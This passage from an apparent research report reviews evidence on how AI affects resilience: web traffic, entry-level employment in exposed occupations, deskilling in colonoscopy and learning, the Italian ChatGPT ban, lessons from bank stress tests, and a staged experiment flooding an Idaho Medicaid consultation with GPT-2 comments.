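- **Time to correct an error.** Wikipedia keeps every version of an article, so researchers could take false statements that editors later removed and calculate how long each one lasted. Experts would also need to check a random sample of articles each year, because errors that nobody has noticed do not appear in the record of corrections.
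- **Number of independent sources.** If three sources each get a fact wrong 10% of the time, independently, all three will be wrong only once in a thousand times. If all three copied the same article, they would all be wrong 10% of the time.

Researchers could then repeat Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's comparison using the time taken to correct an error as the outcome. If errors in English articles began to last longer after May 2024 while those in German articles did not, that would be much better evidence of lost resilience than a fall in visits.

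### From single sites to the whole information system

Results from one site are a poor guide to others. Stack Overflow may be close to a worst case, because ChatGPT was good at programming from the start and could answer many of the site's questions. English Wikipedia lost about 5% of its search visits to AI Overviews. Reddit seems to have gained. A study by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found more comments and more commenters there after AI Overviews arrived. Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google, and AI Overviews often link to Reddit.

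Adding up the losses at individual sites would not give the loss to the whole system either, because a programmer who leaves Stack Overflow may start answering questions on Reddit. But small losses at many sites could matter a great deal if those sites all came to depend on the same few sources.

For news, the most important missing figures are how many reporters publishers employ and how many original stories they produce. A newspaper funded by subscribers could lose 40% of its visits from Google and keep every reporter, while a site funded by advertising might close after a smaller loss. The travel blog The Planet D shut down after its traffic fell by 90% following the launch of AI Overviews, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Its closure removed a source of information, which a fall in visits alone does not do, but a single case can't show how much of the blog's lost traffic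 was due to AI.

Researchers could measure the whole system, rather than individual websites, by testing how well people can find information. Each year they could ask a random sample of people to find out a set of recent facts, such as which local roads had flooded or what the town council had decided, using whatever tools they liked. They would record how many people got the right answer, how long it took, and how many independent sources the answers came from. If accuracy held steady while the number of sources fell from five to one, people would be as well informed as before but more vulnerable to that source making a mistake or closing.

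## Comparisons of workers and firms more and less exposed to AI

Researchers can compare what happened to workers and firms more and less exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release, since few workplaces have a single date when AI arrived, like the launch of AI Overviews. For example, AI can do far more of a customer service agent's work than a truck driver's, and some firms have adopted AI while similar firms have not. These comparisons cover many more people than the studies of websites, but the groups also differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI.

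### How exposure scores work

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do. Researchers usually start from O*NET, a database that breaks each American occupation into tasks, and rate every task. A widely used set of scores, from OpenAI and academic researchers, treats a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Suppose a caseworker has ten equally important tasks and AI could halve the time for four of them, such as drafting letters. The caseworker's score would be about 0.4. *AI and the Labor Market*, from California's Employment Development Department, counts scores of 0.49 or more as high exposure. It places software developers in the high-exposure group and nursing assistants in the low-exposure group.

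Other scores use records of what people ask Claude to do. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, uses one that gives more weight to tasks people hand over to AI completely. By this stricter measure, 40% of American workers have no exposure, and fewer than 10% score 0.4 or higher.

None of these scores measures whether a particular employer uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in late 2024. About 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work where employers did not encourage chatbot use, provide a chatbot or offer training, compared with 93% where employers did all three. An accountant would have the same exposure score in either kind of workplace.

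Measured adoption is closer to what researchers want to know, but firms choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters may already differ from other firms. Exposure scores don't depend on that choice, but highly exposed occupations tend to be office jobs that employ many graduates, so anything else that affects such jobs can look like an effect of AI.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known study of exposed occupations, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. It used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026.

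They found no mass displacement. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups therefore fell by 19% relative to the other three, a gap that was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

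Firms had hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This is some of the better evidence that AI was involved, because it is hard to see why a rise in interest rates, for example, would affect occupations differently depending on how people use Claude.

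Even so, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. The table shows how the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups changes when they adjust for other differences between occupations.

| Adjusted for | Employment of workers aged 22–25, most exposed relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
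| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation, because they began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Adjusting for them barely changes the results, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates don't explain well a fall concentrated in entry-level hiring. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may be a poor guide to how software firms and banks reacted in 2022.

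Education is a bigger problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap, and whether to adjust depends on why graduates were struggling. If AI is best at replacing what people learn from textbooks, then education is part of how AI harms workers, and the adjustment removes some of the effect being measured. If graduates were struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted figure is better.

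The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13% in the ADP records but only 2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20%, and differ most in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey may explain some of the difference, but the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole country.

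### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Employment in exposed occupations was already falling relative to less exposed ones before ChatGPT could have affected it. In the ADP records, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones up to mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022. The fall continued for more than three years after that, which suggests that the end of the boom does not explain all of it.

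Evidence from job postings is different. In Liberty Street Economics, New York Fed economists compared postings for more and less exposed occupations from 2018 to 2025. Postings for more exposed occupations fell relative to the others, but the fall began before 2022, did not clearly speed up after ChatGPT's release, and leveled off after 2023. Within the more exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior positions moved roughly together. The economists concluded that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but is not its main cause.

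Part of the disagreement is about timing. A firm that stops advertising jobs in the spring of 2022 shrinks over the following year or two, as people leave and the firm doesn't replace them. Some of the fall in employment after November 2022 could therefore be a delayed result of decisions made before then. This explanation gets weaker each year the gap between more and less exposed groups keeps widening.

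The two studies also define young workers differently. One classifies job advertisements as junior by their requirements, while the other uses payroll records, which show the age of the person hired. If a firm advertises a junior position and hires an experienced 31-year-old, the count of junior postings stays the same, but a 23-year-old is still unemployed.

### Danish workplaces that adopted AI

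If AI caused the decline in entry-level jobs, the decline should be concentrated at firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard could check this because they linked their survey to government records of hours, earnings and employment at about 7,000 workplaces.

A simple comparison of chatbot users and non-users can mislead. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes since November 2022, the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots every day, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, had no measurable gain in pay.

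Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young workers' jobs more than other workplaces did. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the American decline, although AI could still be responsible in two ways. Firms may have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work soon, whether or not they had adopted it yet. Adopting firms might also have expanded by taking workers from competitors, which would hide a loss of jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard think such spillovers were small, partly because the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20%.

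The study's larger limitation is that its records end in December 2024, when AI at work mostly meant a chatbot that answered questions. They don't cover the systems of 2026, which can finish tasks that take a skilled person a day.

### What firms report and what they spend

American firms rarely say that AI has led them to cut jobs. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026, when 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Of the firms using AI, 66% used it to assist with tasks and 2% reported that it had reduced employment. However, firms that had built AI into their business functions, or invested in it for their operations, tended to have falling employment. Once the analysis accounted for this, individual workers' use of AI was not associated with a decline.

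Both results could be right. A manager who doesn't replace a departing trainee may not think of that as a reduction caused by AI. Or the firms that reorganize around AI may already have been cutting costs, in which case the shrinking would have happened anyway.

Executives also expect small effects. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 executives, mostly chief financial officers, how many jobs AI would add or remove at their own firms. Scaled up to the economy, the answers implied that AI would reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, with large firms shrinking and small ones growing slightly. Asking directly avoids the need for a comparison group, but executives have to guess what they would have done without AI, and they can't see the jobs that competitors lose because of their own firm's use of AI.

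The clearest sign that AI is replacing workers comes from spending on freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used Ramp's payments data to follow businesses that were hiring through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. More than half of those buying freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none three years later, while most had begun paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Among the firms that had relied on freelancers most, AI spending rose by only 3 cents for each dollar cut from freelance spending.

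That figure probably exaggerates the savings. In the next most reliant group it was 30 cents, ten times as much. Stevens could not identify spending on AI from Google or Microsoft, or the cost of the engineers who set the systems up. The study's choice of most exposed firms is also a problem, because it selected those that spent at least 75% of their money on freelancers in one particular quarter. Many were presumably in the middle of an unusual project, and their freelance spending would have fallen afterwards even without AI. Stevens acknowledges that the most exposed firms were already following a somewhat different trend before ChatGPT.

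### Large gaps and small totals

Accounting for the size of each group removes much of the apparent disagreement. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. The shortfall among these young, exposed workers is 21 jobs for every 100 that existed in November 2022. Multiplying the three figures gives at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, spread over three and a half years. A loss of that size is consistent with executives' expectations of a loss below 0.4% in a year and with most firms' reports of no cuts.

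The evidence about the cause still conflicts. The payroll data show a pattern by age and type of AI use that AI would explain well, but job postings fell too early for AI to explain the drop, and the Danish decline was no worse where employers adopted chatbots. AI probably now accounts for some of the weakness in entry-level hiring, particularly since 2025, and the aftermath of the pandemic probably accounts for much of the weakness in 2022 and 2023. The evidence doesn't support a more precise division between the two causes.

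### Savings, benefit claims and trained staff

Job losses and losses of resilience can occur separately. None of these employment studies includes savings, benefit reserves or tax receipts as an outcome, but they do provide indirect evidence about another buffer, the supply of trained people. An occupation that hires fewer 23-year-olds in 2026 will have fewer experienced 35-year-olds in 2038, unless others join later in life. That loss would matter a great deal if people had to take over the work from AI, but little if AI did it reliably.

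The closest evidence on a public buffer comes from unemployment insurance claims. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) matched the occupation on each new claim to a score for exposure to AI. Workers in highly exposed occupations filed 30.3% of claims from 2023 to 2025, compared with 27.8% from 2017 to 2019, but the increase was not statistically significant. There was no statewide surge through May 2026.

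Some groups did worse. Monthly claims from people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed occupations rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed workers also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area. The 2023 peak was probably due more to technology firms undoing their pandemic hiring than to AI, but that explanation fits less well with claims still being high three years later.

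The tracker can detect concentrated layoffs. Hyman and colleagues studied six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI, and found a clear jump in benefit claims in the week of the layoffs. About 58% of the people affected filed within ten weeks. But the tracker misses almost everyone in the two groups for which the evidence of harm is strongest. Graduates who can't find a job have usually not earned enough to qualify for benefits, and self-employed freelancers can't claim them.

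New claims also measure the load on the insurance system, not its reserve. California pays up to $450 a week for up to 26 weeks. Someone who finds work after four weeks costs the state at most $1,800, while someone who doesn't find work in that time costs up to $11,700. The same number of claims could therefore cost several times more if exposed workers took longer to find new jobs. The tracker would be a much more useful measure of resilience if it also reported how many weeks claimants in each exposure group draw benefits, especially alongside the balance of the fund that pays for those benefits.

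Researchers have estimated which households have savings to fall back on, but not whether AI is changing those savings. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) scored 356 occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. According to Brookings, the score combines savings, age, the density of the local job market and how easily skills transfer to other work. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, had high exposure and low capacity to adapt.

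This is moderately good news, but the people most at risk can be worse off than the average for their occupation. Software developers as a group may have healthy savings, while a 23-year-old new to the job probably does not. Income also varies a lot among exposed workers. The San Francisco Fed's *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers* (2025) counted more than 6 million highly exposed workers in lower-income households, about a fifth of all highly exposed workers.

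AI could affect savings even among people who keep their jobs. According to the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026), fear of losing a job to AI grew sharply between December 2024 and December 2025 and affected how much households expected to save. More workers expected to save less, even though people who fear losing their income have a reason to save more. These findings are about expected rather than actual savings.

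Some evidence also points to a gain in resilience. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, often a better-paid one. If chatbots help people learn unfamiliar work, a laid-off clerk might recover faster with them. The Danish study does not test this, because most of the workers who moved presumably chose to, and changing jobs may be far harder in a recession than in good times.

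### A gap without job losses

Comparing groups cannot detect a change that affects everyone, as the example of the towns showed, and it can also show a difference when the total has not changed. Suppose that, of 100 young workers, 57 are in exposed occupations and 43 are in others, as in the ADP data. AI then leads five who would have become junior accountants or programmers to take jobs in less exposed occupations instead, so all 100 still have jobs. The exposed group falls 9%, to 52, and the other group grows 12%, to 48. A researcher would report that employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen 18% relative to the other group, almost exactly the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

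In the payroll data, total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 1.9% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment grew in every older age group. So the number of jobs held by young workers changed, not just their distribution, but the data can't show how many young people would have had jobs without AI.

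## What people can still do when AI is taken away

The ability to keep working without AI is a buffer, and researchers can test it by taking AI away, without waiting for a disaster. They can't learn how any worker would manage without AI by comparing workers with each other.

Output can fall after AI disappears even if no one has lost any skill. Suppose a benefits office has 10 caseworkers who each decide 10 claims a day by hand. With AI each can decide 25, so the office keeps only four of them and still decides 100 claims a day. If the AI fails, four caseworkers with their old skills could decide 40 claims a day. If they are out of practice and manage only six each, they could decide 24. The office is then 76 claims a day short, 60 because of the staff cuts and 16 because of lost skill. Nearly all the research so far concerns lost skill.

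### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centers introduced such software in late 2021 and then randomly chose which days to use it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the software was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after, a relative fall of about a fifth.

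That would be a large loss of skill in a very short time, but other things also changed. Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani suggested that the heavier workload might have left doctors rushed or tired. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the patients also differed between the two periods and that the study had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń's team adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they did not adjust for workload.

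Detection on the days with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before the doctors had any AI, though that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Either a heavier workload or a habit of looking less carefully would lower detection on days with and without AI. Polish centers that lost their screening patients and never adopted AI would have been a good comparison group.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Newer results point away from deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The Norwegian figures count patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so their level isn't comparable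 with that of the Polish figures.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since the Norwegians had stopped using AI when they were tested, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), counts against that explanation. Unaided detection did not decline at a center that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, though the extra experience gained in that time could have hidden some loss.

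The Polish and Norwegian results do not necessarily conflict. Allowing for chance, the Polish fall could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points, and the change among the experienced Norwegians could be anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. A real loss of 2 to 5 points would fit both. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

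The evidence for deskilling among experienced doctors is therefore weak, and we can learn little from it about doctors who have had AI since their training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) is the only study of that second group here. It looked at six doctors and found that training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies.

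### Skills that people never learn

Beginners risk never acquiring the skill. This risk is easier to study because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. After a review lesson, some classes practiced math problems with only their textbooks and notes. Others also had either a chatbot much like ChatGPT or a guarded version that gave hints but withheld the answer. Teachers had supplied the guarded version with correct solutions and common mistakes. All the students then took an exam without any help.

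| Practiced with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 14 points higher | 5 points lower |
| Guarded chatbot | 36 points higher | No clear change |

The ordinary chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time, but its mistakes do not seem to have caused most of the harm. The students' most common message just asked for the answer, so many of them skipped practice that would have helped them on the exam. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the guarded one overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A survey that asks people whether AI has weakened their skills could therefore fail to detect a loss.

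Adults show a similar pattern. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Some participants had an AI assistant while they worked through a series of problems, but lost it without warning for the last three.

| Experiment | Solved without AI, after using it | Solved by those who never had it |
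|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu's team left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems. Weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers, so more of them stayed in the AI group. When the team repeated the experiment and screened people before they got the AI, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

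The participants could not have forgotten how to add fractions in ten minutes. The people without AI had more practice, and some of those who lost access to AI seem to have stopped trying. That group skipped significantly more problems in two of the three experiments. But participants lost no money by giving up, because their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right. A nurse whose software fails mid-shift has much better reasons to persist, so these experiments may exaggerate how badly people would do in an emergency. Osmani similarly suggested that the Polish doctors may have changed their habits without losing any ability.

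Professionals also have to keep learning new skills. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment by two Anthropic researchers in which 52 programmers did two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write all the code. The group with AI was not significantly faster on average and scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterward. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is the skill a programmer needs when AI writes faulty code.

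The programmers who relied on the assistant to write or fix their code averaged less than 40% on the quiz, while those who used it to understand the code averaged at least 65%. This fits the result with the guarded chatbot, but it is weaker evidence because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and Shen and Tamkin sorted them into groups of only two to seven people. The assistant was also an older chatbot, but *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports the same kind of harm to understanding, along with a gain in productivity, from coding agents, which do much more of the work themselves.

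All these experiments tested people immediately or soon after they had used AI, so they can't show whether the gap lasts, or whether someone who needed the skill could make up for lost practice in an afternoon.

### Italy's ban and other interruptions

Sometimes people lose access to AI without a researcher arranging it. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until late April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the code that more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries posted on GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

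Italians quickly turned to tools that disguise a user's location, so many programmers probably got ChatGPT back. The recovery therefore doesn't show that they had learned to manage without AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the search for workarounds caused some of the disruption. These tools can get around a national ban, but they don't help when the supplier's own computers are down.

Even the initial fall is uncertain. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers, the same two economists found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so hardly anyone could have lost a skill by relying on it. The ban is better evidence about how people react to an interruption than about long-term dependence.

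Service outages happen more often and affect every user at once. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that investors traded fewer shares while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies with fresh news, which is good evidence that some investors relied on it. But investors can wait until the evening to read a company's results, and most office workers can put a task off for a few hours, so a short outage mostly shows which work can wait. To learn about skill from an outage, an institution would have to record how much urgent work its staff completed, how many mistakes they made and how long they took to catch up.

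### What usage logs can show

Logs of conversations with AI cover far more people than any experiment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to believe false things about the world, if the person leaves moral judgments to Claude, or if Claude takes over a decision that should reflect the person's own values. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send Claude's messages word for word.

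Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Even a rare problem can affect many people. At a rate of one in 2,000, 100 million conversations would include 50,000 cases.

In a separate set of conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. Different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more and confide in it more often.

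They measured potential because they could rarely tell from a log what someone went on to believe or do. A person may ask Claude whether to leave a partner, read a confident answer and ignore it. Some conversations did seem to involve real harm, as when people regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. But users rated the conversations with moderate or severe potential higher than average, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to harm, just as the Turkish students' opinions were a poor guide to their own learning.

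The study also does not measure whether people can carry on without AI. A programmer who could no longer write code without Claude would not count as disempowered, as long as the code did what the programmer wanted. The researchers rated each conversation separately to protect privacy, so they could not see whether a person became more dependent over a year.

### Does it matter if people lose an obsolete skill?

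Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who have GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars. Few people would call that a loss of power, and most lost skills are probably no more worth regretting.

Colonoscopy shows how strong this objection can be. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't, a gain of 8 percentage points. Suppose a group of hospitals examines 100 patients a day, the AI fails on ten days a year, and the doctors have lost as much unaided skill as the Polish study suggests. Over the other 355 days, the AI helps them find adenomas in 2,840 more patients. Over the ten days without it, they miss adenomas in 60 patients because of lost skill. The hospitals could also rebook the patients scheduled on those ten days for the following week.

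The calculation depends on the AI being available nearly all the time and on the work being able to wait when it isn't, which is not true of an emergency call or an aircraft coming in to land. It also compares averages, while resilience is about how well people cope on the worst days. If a cyberattack disables the same software in every hospital in a country for two months, hospitals cannot send patients to a neighbor where it still works. The computer scientist Catherine Menon, commenting on the Polish study, warned that doctors used to AI might do worse than they did before they had it if an attack suddenly took it away.

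The AI must also be reliable while it is running. A navigator knows at once when GPS fails completely, but an AI system that wrongly rejects one claim in ten may look normal unless someone knows enough about claims to notice. The gap in debugging skill among Shen and Tamkin's programmers is worrying because people may lose the ability to check AI before it becomes good enough to go unchecked. Aviation has faced this problem for years, and Bastani and colleagues note that US regulators advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly when it failed.

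The objection is right about many skills, but it doesn't apply to urgent work, work that many institutions do with the same software, or work in which mistakes are hard to see. A government could use those criteria to decide which skills are worth preserving.

### Testing whole professions

None of these studies shows whether a country is losing its ability to manage without AI, but regular tests of people in critical professions could. Each year, a random sample of nurses, air traffic controllers, benefits caseworkers and power grid operators would do realistic tasks without AI, and graders who did not know which year the work came from would mark it. Ordinary records of output can't replace such a test. Yao (2026) argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, using the records of 10,419 competitive programmers, that two people can produce the same work with AI and differ greatly in what they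 have learned.

The tests would have to start soon, because later scores mean little without a baseline from people who learned the job before AI. They would also need more participants than most existing studies had. Researchers need about 1,250 attempts in each round for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 30% to 25%, and more if the same few people make many of the attempts. Both groups in the Norwegian trial had fewer attempts than that in each phase.

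Keeping participants from using AI during the test is difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in a second pilot after explicit warnings. The researchers solved the problem by switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens.

Hospitals could get some of the data more cheaply by copying the Polish centers and switching AI off on random days. But if the trials' estimates of the benefits are correct, that would mean missing adenomas in about 8 of every 100 patients examined on those days. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known results would be safer, though they may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested.

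A good test would also measure recovery. Caseworkers who manage six claims on their first day without AI might return to ten by the end of the week, and an office whose staff relearn quickly is much more resilient than one whose new recruits never learned to do the work. The results should therefore separate people who trained before AI from those who trained with it. Some tasks should include AI that gives wrong answers, to find out whether staff notice.

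The most useful result for each institution would be the share of its normal workload that its present staff could handle without AI. For the benefits office at the start of this section, that share is 24%. It reflects both lost skill and staff cuts, and tests of individuals miss the effect of staff cuts. If the share fell over several years, a difference-in-differences analysis could help show whether AI was responsible.

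## Stress tests and simulated shocks

Switching AI off on an ordinary day shows whether a benefits office could do its usual work without it. In a recession, the office would also have far more claims. Testing whether it would cope means imagining a recession and simulating the effects on the office or a model of it. Bank regulators have long run tests like this, and some of those tests have gone badly wrong.

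### How regulators test a bank

A bank's capital is the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. Losses come out of this buffer first, so depositors are safe as long as some of it is left. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) describes capital as a guard against uncertainty.

To stress-test a bank, regulators write a scenario, such as a deep recession. They estimate what the bank would lose and earn, work out how much capital it would have left, and compare that with a pass mark. Suppose a bank has loans of 1,000, after weighting them for risk, and capital of 80. In the scenario it loses 70 on bad loans and earns 40 from the rest of its business, which leaves capital of 50. If the pass mark is 6% of its risk-weighted loans, or 60, the bank has to raise another 10.

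In early 2009, during a financial crisis, American regulators stress-tested the 19 largest bank holding companies. These companies held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system, according to Bernanke (2009), *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*. In the scenario, unemployment averaged 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010, and house prices kept falling. Each bank had to end the scenario with capital worth at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets, most of it in common stock. According to headlines collected by beSpacific, the tests found that losses could reach $599 billion and that ten firms needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital.

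The test took about ten weeks and showed how much money each of the ten firms that fell short needed. They had six months to raise it. According to GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, they could raise it privately or get it from a government program.

Regulators meant the scenario to be worse than what they expected, but unemployment in 2009 averaged 9.3%, higher than the scenario assumed. The large banks survived anyway. This is only modest evidence that the test was sound, because the government was supporting the banking system in several other ways at the time, which may have hidden weaknesses in the banks.

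### Banks that passed and then failed

In July 2010, European regulators published the results of a stress test of 91 banks. 84 passed, including Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland. Four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. A tougher test by the Irish central bank in March 2011 found that four banks needed another €24 billion. The European test had greatly underestimated losses on Irish property loans, and a stress test that uses the wrong loan values gives the wrong result even if the simulated recession is severe.

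Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, passed the 2011 European stress test with capital at 10.4% of its risk-weighted assets in the test scenario, against a pass mark of 5%. It collapsed three months later. Dexia had funded long-term loans with short-term borrowing, and it ran out of cash when its lenders stopped renewing that borrowing. The pass mark covered only capital, which Dexia still had on paper.

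Regulators responded to both kinds of failure. Before the 2014 European test, inspectors reviewed the banks' loan books so that the test would start from more accurate figures. New rules required banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In 2016, European regulators dropped the single pass mark, and supervisors used the test results to help set each bank's capital requirement.

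A stress test of a benefits office could overstate its resilience in two ways. If managers report that 40 caseworkers can decide claims by hand, but only 15 still can, the office will pass when it should fail. The test could also overlook whether an AI outage would lock caseworkers out of the claimants' files, which would stop the office from working even if all 40 could decide claims by hand.

### Machine-written comments in Idaho

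Regulators test banks against hypothetical scenarios, but a researcher can also stage a small shock at a real institution. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes a shock that Weiss staged in a federal consultation in October 2019. The federal agency in charge had asked for public comments on Idaho's proposal to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes.

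Weiss trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 18,896 comments from similar consultations in 17 other states. The model produced about 179,000 new comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them, picked the best 1,001, and had a program submit them over four days. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments the agency received. After 897 submissions the website seems to have blocked Weiss's computer, so the program sent the rest through internet addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. Weiss estimated that such an operation would cost under $100.

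Weiss tested whether people could spot the machine-written comments. He recruited participants online and kept the 108 who could recognize obvious examples. They then classified a mixture of comments from the consultation and were right 49.6% of the time, about the same as chance. They attributed 31% of the machine-written comments to a bot, but also 33% of the others, so their labels did not help to tell the two apart. However, they spent an average of only 13.5 seconds on each comment, and an official who reads Medicaid comments as part of their job might do better.

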